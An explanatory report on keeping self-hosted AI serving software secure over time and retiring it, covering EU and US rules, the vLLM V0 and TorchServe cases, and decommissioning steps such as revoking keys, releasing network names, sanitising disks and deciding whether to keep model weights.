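Suppose a company began selling an AI assistant in late December 2025 for customers to run on their own servers. The assistant used vLLM 0.13.0, released days earlier, and a model that could read text, pictures and video. Independent testers found no serious flaws. The company has not changed the product since, and its customers still use it in December 2026.

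It would fail the same test today because that version of vLLM has the video flaw, the decompression-bomb flaw and the two files that ignore the setting that forbids running a repository's code. These flaws existed in December 2025, but nobody had published them yet.

Under ETSI's standard, the product met the testing requirement when the company released it, and no mandatory provision calls for a new test. The company still does not comply, because patched versions of vLLM exist and it has not provided them. If it could not update the product, it could comply by warning customers and giving them a workable mitigation.

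According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the CRA generally applies to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The company therefore has no duty under the Act to repair the flaws in this product. It does have to report any flaw that it knows attackers are exploiting, because the duty to report covers older products too, but it does not have to search its old products for attacks. The duty to report continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to guidance the Commission published in July 2026.

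A substantial modification to an old product would bring it under the full Act. According to the Act's introductory text, a security update is not a substantial modification if it only reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. Companies therefore have little reason to withhold such updates to avoid the full requirements.

The AI Act has a similar exemption. An assistant that selected job applicants would be a high-risk system. If it was sold before the new rules apply, however, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if they are never changed. Both EU laws spare companies from redesigning old products, but they leave some of the most outdated software outside the rules.

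CISA's directive BOD 26-04 has no such exemption, because its deadlines depend on a machine's current flaws, not on when it was built. A federal agency that ran the assistant would have to act on each flaw by its deadline.

RAND's levels are the hardest to keep meeting, because attackers can improve while the system stays the same. A level 2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for about 60 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Zero Energy network. The test conditions favoured the model, so the comparison is rough, but defences that met level 2 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

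In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof may be relevant to attacks on a model's behaviour, where nobody can list every harmful prompt in advance. The case for updating the assistant doesn't depend on the proof, because the flaws in vLLM are ordinary programming mistakes with published fixes.

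What EN 304 223 requires of a supplier can depend on how the contract cites it. ETSI's own rule is that a reference to a specific version means only that version, while a reference without one means the latest. A contract that requires "EN 304 223 V2.1.1" will still mean the December 2025 text in ten years. One that requires "EN 304 223" might follow each new edition, though a careful lawyer would say so explicitly. The standard sets no deadline for repairing flaws, so a customer who wants the AI system kept safe should put one in the contract, counted in days from the publication of each flaw.

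## When an AI system should be retired and how to shut it down

Amazon and Meta jointly maintained TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models. PyTorch now states on the project's page that there are "no planned updates, bug fixes, new features, or security patches". Anyone can still download and run TorchServe, and a company that does so in December 2026 may not be violating any law or contract. But nobody will fix the next flaw, so the company has to decide for itself how long to keep using it.

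### Deprecated, suspended, isolated, replaced or decommissioned

People use "retired" for several different states, and in most of them an attacker still has something to attack.

| State | What has happened | Does the old system still run? |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | The maintainer advises against using a feature or version and plans to remove it | Yes |
| Suspension | The operator has switched the system off but can switch it on again | No, but its keys and data remain |
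| Isolation | The operator has cut the system off from most of the network | Yes, for fewer callers |
| Replacement | Another system has taken over the work | Often, until somebody remembers to stop it |
| Decommissioning | The operator has removed the system for good and dealt with its access rights, data and copies | No |

NVIDIA's *Deprecations*, the list of changes to its Dynamo serving framework, defines a deprecated feature as one that still works but prints a warning, and a removed feature as one that is gone. An operator who never reads the warnings learns of a removal when an upgrade fails.

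Suspending a system is riskier than it looks, because a server that has been off for six months has missed six months of patches, and whoever switches it on again may not think of that.

Retiring a model is a separate decision from retiring the software that serves it. A company can move a sound model from TorchServe to a supported server and keep using the model for years. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring model because it marked down women's applications, a fault that replacing the inference engine would not have fixed.

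### How vLLM retired its old engine

vLLM's maintainers retired a piece of software partly instead of repairing it. Their old engine, V0, unpickled messages sent between machines, one of the ShadowMQ flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records their advice, which was to keep such installations on a secure network. The newer V1 engine did not have the flaw.

| vLLM version | State of the V0 engine |
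|---|---|
| 0.8.0 | Off by default, but operators could switch it on |
| 0.9.2 (July 2025) | Last version with V0 intact |
| 0.10.0 | Maintainers began deleting V0 code |
| 0.11.0 | No V0 code left |

The flaw became public in May 2025, between the first two of these versions. The release notes for 0.9.2, which SourceForge (2025) reproduces, urged users to move to V1.

The sources don't establish which version first fixed the flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version, but parts of V0 remained until 0.11.0. The faulty channel may have been among the first parts deleted. An operator doesn't need to find out, because 0.11.0 and later versions are safe from this flaw either way.

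The maintainers' decision was reasonable because few people used V0 across several machines and a replacement already existed. In the same record, CISA found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, though a successful one would give them total control. Under CISA's 2026 patching directive, a federal agency with a private V0 cluster could have waited for its next scheduled upgrade.

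The decision left some users worse off. vLLM's V1 guide lists some features as removed and says the project will reconsider them only if there is strong demand. V1 is also slower when a user asks how likely the model found each word of the prompt, because it ignores its cached results and processes the whole prompt again. A team that depended on something V1 lacked might have stayed on 0.9.2, but it would then have missed later security fixes, including the one for the video flaw in 0.14.1.

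### TorchServe after the end of support

TorchServe had no successor inside the same project. Its last release was 0.12.0, on 30 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on software packages. The last change to the code came on 6 August 2025, and by 11 August PyTorch had archived the repository, which makes it read-only, with several hundred issues still open.

An operator could easily miss that TorchServe is no longer being patched. The standard install command still works, and the Ecosyste.ms record of September 2026 has no status marking the package as abandoned. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe opens with a notice about the missing patches, but the table below it still lists version 0.11.1 as supported. An automated check of the repository gave it zero out of ten for maintenance and ten out of ten for having a security policy, though the second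 score shows only that a policy file exists.

The project page is also a poor guide to safe use. According to the page, TorchServe now requires a login token by default, but the sample commands for language models turn this requirement off. The page still describes TorchServe as the default way to serve PyTorch models on Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. That may be out of date, and no one maintains the page anymore.

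### Four reasons to retire a system

End of support is a reason to set a retirement date, but seldom a reason to switch a system off the same day. The software does not become weaker when support ends, but every flaw found afterward stays unpatched. An operator can sometimes delay retirement by paying another company for patches or by maintaining a copy of the code. Few companies can maintain a copy well, because somebody has to watch every dependency as well as the program itself.

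A serious flaw that the operator can neither patch nor adequately mitigate is more urgent. Whether a mitigation is adequate depends on the installation, because a measure that protects an internal server may do nothing for a public one. If no measure keeps likely attackers away from the flaw, the operator should suspend the system at once and decide its future afterwards.

The third reason to retire a system is that it fails a binding requirement and nobody can fix the failure before the deadline. A missing document seldom justifies retirement. For example, a company that lacks the disclosure policy ETSI requires can write one in an afternoon.

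The last reason to retire a system is that it has no responsible owner. Without one, nobody reads the advisories, approves the downtime for a patch or responds when a tester reports a break-in. This is the easiest problem to solve if somebody is willing to take the system on. If nobody is, the organisation may not need it much.

### Official rules that force a shutdown

The KEV catalogue already contains one such rule, which required US federal agencies to stop using LiteLLM if the vendor had no mitigation for the spring 2026 flaw.

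In February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on edge devices, which are machines at the border of a network, such as firewalls and routers. Agencies had three months to report which devices they owned from a CISA list of unsupported models, and have a year to remove them. They have until August 2027 to remove any other unsupported edge devices they find. The directive treats the end of support as sufficient reason to remove a device, even if it has no known unpatched flaw.

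An agency could replace an old firewall to comply with the directive and leave TorchServe running behind it, because an inference server is not an edge device in the ordinary sense. The long deadlines also show that even CISA does not expect anyone to remove unsupported equipment immediately.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI systems that do not meet a set of minimum practices. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply them. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, for example if compliance would create an unacceptable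 obstacle to critical operations.

These practices mainly concern the decisions a system makes, so a benefits model could meet them and still run on an unsupported server. An agency could also have to discontinue a model whose server is well patched. The agency therefore needs to check the model against the memorandum and the server against CISA's directives.

### A decision procedure for a legacy server

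An operator can combine the reasons above into five questions, in an order that deals with the immediate danger first.

1. Who owns the system? If nobody accepts responsibility within a week, the security team becomes its temporary owner and may switch it off.
2. Could an attacker use a known flaw in it today? If so, patch it or mitigate the flaw. If neither is possible, suspend the system.
3. Will somebody repair the next flaw? If not, set a date for decommissioning.
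4. Does a law, directive or contract require an earlier date? If so, use that one.
5. What would stop working without it? The answer decides whether the system can stay off until a replacement is ready or has to run in isolation.

Suppose an insurer finds a server running TorchServe 0.8.1 in December 2026. The server sorts photographs of damaged cars, and three internal programs depend on it. The engineer who built it has left, so the head of claims agrees to take responsibility for it.

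The second question reveals a serious flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026) describes request forgery in TorchServe's default settings, with a severity score of 9.8. The flaw, which also lets a stranger write files to the server's disk, had been public since 2023, and TorchServe 0.8.2 fixed it. Old patches remain available after support ends, so the insurer can test the final release, 0.12.0, on a replica and then move to it. It also lets only the three programs reach the server, limits the port for managing models to one administrator, and checks that the login token is on.

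Nobody will repair the next flaw, so the insurer sets a date three months away for retiring the server. No binding rule requires an earlier date. Claims staff can sort photographs by hand for a few days, so the insurer can suspend the server if another serious flaw appears before then.

The insurer keeps the model and moves it to a supported server such as Triton. Most of the work will probably be adapting TorchServe's "handlers", the Python code that prepares each photograph and interprets the result, because the new server can't use them as they are. The insurer sends both servers the same photographs for two weeks and compares the results. Once the new server has taken over, the insurer has to shut down the old one, or it will have two servers to defend.

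The answers would differ for a public server running the same software. A stranger could reach every new flaw, so three months would be hard to justify.

### "It fails the standard, so retire it"

The argument in the heading is incomplete. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The system fails a requirement.
2. The requirement applies to this system.
3. Nobody can bring the system into line in time.
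4. Continuing to run it, in any form, is worse than stopping.

People who make the argument usually prove the first claim and assume the others. The second claim doesn't hold for a company that merely dislikes its score on a voluntary checklist, and the third doesn't hold for most missing patches. The main objections are to the fourth claim.

One objection to retiring a system is that people may still need the service. Spain's interior ministry uses a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence, and critics say it has underestimated the danger to some women. If the ministry switched it off overnight, police would still have to decide whom to protect first. They would need enough trained officers to assess every case themselves, and an organisation that has relied on software for years may no longer have them. This is a strong reason to avoid an abrupt shutdown,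 but the ministry could train people while the system still runs, so it is a weak reason to keep the system for good.

The replacement may be worse, which is a reason to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but not to choose the one without a maintainer. A new server brings new flaws, unfamiliar settings and perhaps wrong answers. Triton had the chain of flaws that Wiz found in 2025, but NVIDIA repaired it in under three months. Nobody would repair a similar chain in TorchServe, which has no maintainer.

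The objection from isolation is the best of the three, because isolation often does work for a time. Its weakness is that flaws pile up. Suppose researchers find λ serious flaws a year in an unsupported program, and each open flaw leads to q break-ins a year on average, even on a private network. After s years there are λs open flaws, so the expected number of break-ins by year t is

∫₀ᵗ λqs ds = λqt²/2.

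With four new flaws a year and q at 0.05, the expected harm is 0.1 after one year and 0.4 after two. If somebody patched each flaw within a month, it would be only about 0.03 after two years. These inputs are invented, and attackers may lose interest in a program that hardly anyone uses. The exact numbers matter less than the fact that expected harm grows with the square of the time in isolation. Doubling that time quadruples the expected harm, and each extension of the same length adds more than the one before, so isolation needs an end date.

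### Why organisations actually abandon AI systems

Security flaws barely feature in research on why organisations abandon AI systems. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which the responsible organisation had stopped developing or using the system. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. A case can have several reasons for abandonment.

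| Reason | Incident cases (of 91) | Abandoned projects in the survey (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people involved | 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 6 |
| Changes within the organisation | 3 | 8 |

The incident figures come from the paper's text. Its summary table differs on four of them, including 37 legal cases instead of 38 and ten organisational ones instead of three. The survey figures leave out five projects that respondents thought their employers should have abandoned but didn't.

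The two columns differ partly because they cover projects abandoned at different stages. In the database, 85% of the systems were already in use when the organisation gave them up, usually after public criticism. Most of the survey projects failed before they reached use, because the data was poor, the model performed badly or managers lost interest. Twelve projects are too few to support percentages.

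"Privacy and security" was a reason in 41 of the incident cases and one of the survey projects, but Chappidi and Singh's example of it is surveillance. Their list of reasons has no entry for an unpatched flaw or the end of support, although a respondent could have put either under the cost of maintenance.

Security concerns can lead to retirements that the database does not record. A company that quietly replaces an old inference server causes no controversy, so there would be no reason to include it. The researchers also looked for decisions about whole AI systems, whereas many infrastructure retirements leave the model in service.

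An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), could not have found such cases either, because it defined abandonment as a response to harm caused by an algorithm. It examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of them successful, and drew partly on the same database. Most of the successful campaigns ended with the owner choosing to stop. Courts and regulators took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost care benefits because of an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts.

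Both studies found that abandoned systems come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but later ran them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its hiring software and kept selling the rest. Several practitioners in the survey expected their employers to revive a project once there was more time or staff. Security teams therefore have reason to record why a system went out of service and what would have to change before anyone switched it on again.

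### Dependants, notice and credentials

Published standards offer more guidance on how to shut a system down than on when to do so. Under ETSI's Principle 13, a developer or operator who decides to decommission a system must involve the data custodians, the people who control access to its data, and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The principle applies only once somebody has made that decision. It doesn't specify which data are "applicable" or mention keys, network names or backups.

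The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has 148 criteria, seven of which concern decommissioning. The agency's guidance marks all seven as required but only recommends adversarial testing.

The first step is to find out who depends on the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an impact analysis covering dependencies and any alternatives needed to keep services running. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on AI systems that process personal data, recommends checking both upstream, for the jobs and suppliers that send data to the system, and downstream, for the programs that use its output. For instance, if a bank retires its fraud detector but forgets one connection, customers might keep receiving false alarms.

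Documentation rarely lists every program that depends on an AI system. The server's logs are better, since they show which addresses and keys have called it. They need to cover a long enough period, because a program that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month of logs. An operator can also switch the system off for an hour, on an announced date, and see who reports problems.

The next step is to give notice of the closure. Australian agencies must tell staff, partners and users when the system will close, why, and what they can use instead. Early notice also reveals dependants that do not appear in the logs.

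On shutdown day, the operator stops new requests, lets current ones finish and then revokes credentials. These usually include the keys callers use to access the old system and the keys the old system uses to access other services, such as cloud storage, databases and paid model services. Leaving the second set active is more dangerous. Deleting the file that contains a key doesn't revoke the key, as LiteLLM found in October 2026.

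Shutting down an AI agent takes extra work because it may have its own accounts, tools and stored memory. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* addendum requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes and to remove or repurpose its memory, logs and tools.

### Names that somebody else can take over

Before giving up a retired machine's network address, the operator should delete the record of any name that points to it. If a company returns a cloud machine to the provider but leaves assistant.example.com pointing to its address, the provider may assign that address to another customer, who then receives whatever is still sent to the name. For a retired AI assistant, that could include employees' questions and the keys their programs send with them. If the company owns a whole domain that was built into products, it may be worth paying to renew it for years after the service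 has closed.

Hugging Face accounts have had the same weakness. Programs usually load a model by its owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deleted the account, somebody else could register the owner's name and upload a different model under the same model name, which programs would then fetch. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described this as "model namespace reuse" in September 2025. The team took over abandoned names whose models were still listed in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and ran its own code by deploying those models.

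Closing an unused account puts everyone who still relies on its models at risk, because an impostor could take over the account name. A publisher who retires a model should therefore keep the account, even if it is empty. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the model or by pinning it to one exact revision, which an impostor's repository would not contain.

### Copies, disks and records

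Deleting a model from its server does not remove other copies, which may be in cloud storage, container images, backups, the disks of other GPU machines and engineers' laptops. Conversations can also remain in logs and stored KV caches. If the operator kept an inventory of where each model went, finding and deleting this data takes a few days. Without one, the operator can search storage for files with the same hash as the original weights, but this misses adapted and compressed versions.

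Media sanitisation means making data on a disk or other medium unrecoverable. Ordinary deletion usually removes only the reference to a file, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies to wipe servers, storage devices and network components, and to end cloud services so that no data remains. NIST's guide, SP 800-88, describes three levels of sanitisation.

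| Treatment | What it involves | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting or resetting the medium with its normal commands | Ordinary recovery software |
| Purge | Stronger methods, such as a disk's built-in erase function or destroying its encryption key | Laboratory recovery |
| Destroy | Shredding, melting or burning the medium | Any recovery or reuse |

Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state disks, the usual kind in GPU servers, because they keep spare areas that normal commands can't reach. Cloud customers can't shred the disks they rent, so the practical method is cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting the data from the start and destroying the key at the end, and works only if no copy of the key survives.

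Australian agencies must keep all the records they need to show compliance in later audits, including records of the system's retirement. An operator can meet this requirement and still follow ETSI's rule on deleting configuration details by choosing which records to keep before wiping anything, removing live keys from them and storing them elsewhere. The European course also advises recording what was deleted, when, and on whose authority.

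The most important records to keep may be those of past decisions, because an owner who deletes the only list of people an algorithm affected can't go back and correct its decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use never reconsidered its past decisions. Britain's exam boards were an exception, withdrawing the grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and replacing them with teachers' assessments.

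### What remains in the organisation

Frimpong (2026) uses the term "AI debris" for the effects that continue after an AI system is gone. They include damaged trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, contaminated records, procedures that still assume the system's output, and uncorrected harm to particular people. For instance, a bank may delete its risk model but leave the model's scores in thousands of customer files, where the next model will learn from them.

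Frimpong's main evidence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, when the system was no longer in use. That year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The other case, Amazon's hiring tool, is much weaker because, as Frimpong acknowledges, no public evidence shows how it affected Amazon's later hiring.

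The paper proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing a system. It begins with a written decision and an archive of the system's outputs, followed by checks for contaminated data and outdated procedures, and it makes a named officer responsible for what remains. It has no step for revoking credentials or dealing with network names, so an organisation would need to combine it with a technical checklist. Most of the steps would be excessive for a server that only sorted photographs of cars.

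Frimpong acknowledges that organisations may not want to follow the protocol because it requires them to record their own failures, which a court could use against them. Frimpong proposes making the protocol a condition of contracts or licences, and giving some legal protection to organisations that report honestly. Without these measures, Frimpong points out, organisations with the least to hide are the most likely to volunteer.

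### Deleting or keeping the weights

A company that retires a model must decide whether to delete its weights. Deleting them removes the risk of theft and may be legally required, since a model can memorise personal data from its training. The European course recommends treating the weights like the raw data unless someone has shown that personal data can't be extracted from them. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built on data they should not have had.

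Deletion is also irreversible. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the company may need the model as evidence of how the decision was made. Researchers may also want to compare the model with later ones. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility, which it considers uncertain, that models have interests of their own.

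An operator can keep a model's weights after shutting down the server that ran them. The operator can encrypt the file, store it offline with its hash and settings, keep the key separately, and set a date to review the decision to keep the weights. An archived copy has no open port and needs no patches. Reproducing an old answer exactly may also require the same versions of the serving engine and its libraries, with their unpatched flaws. The operator can archive that software too, and run it only on a machine without a network connection.

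If the company had used an unmodified public model, deleting its copy would not protect the weights, because anyone could download them. The company might still want to keep its copy, since the publisher could take the model down before the applicant's case reached court.
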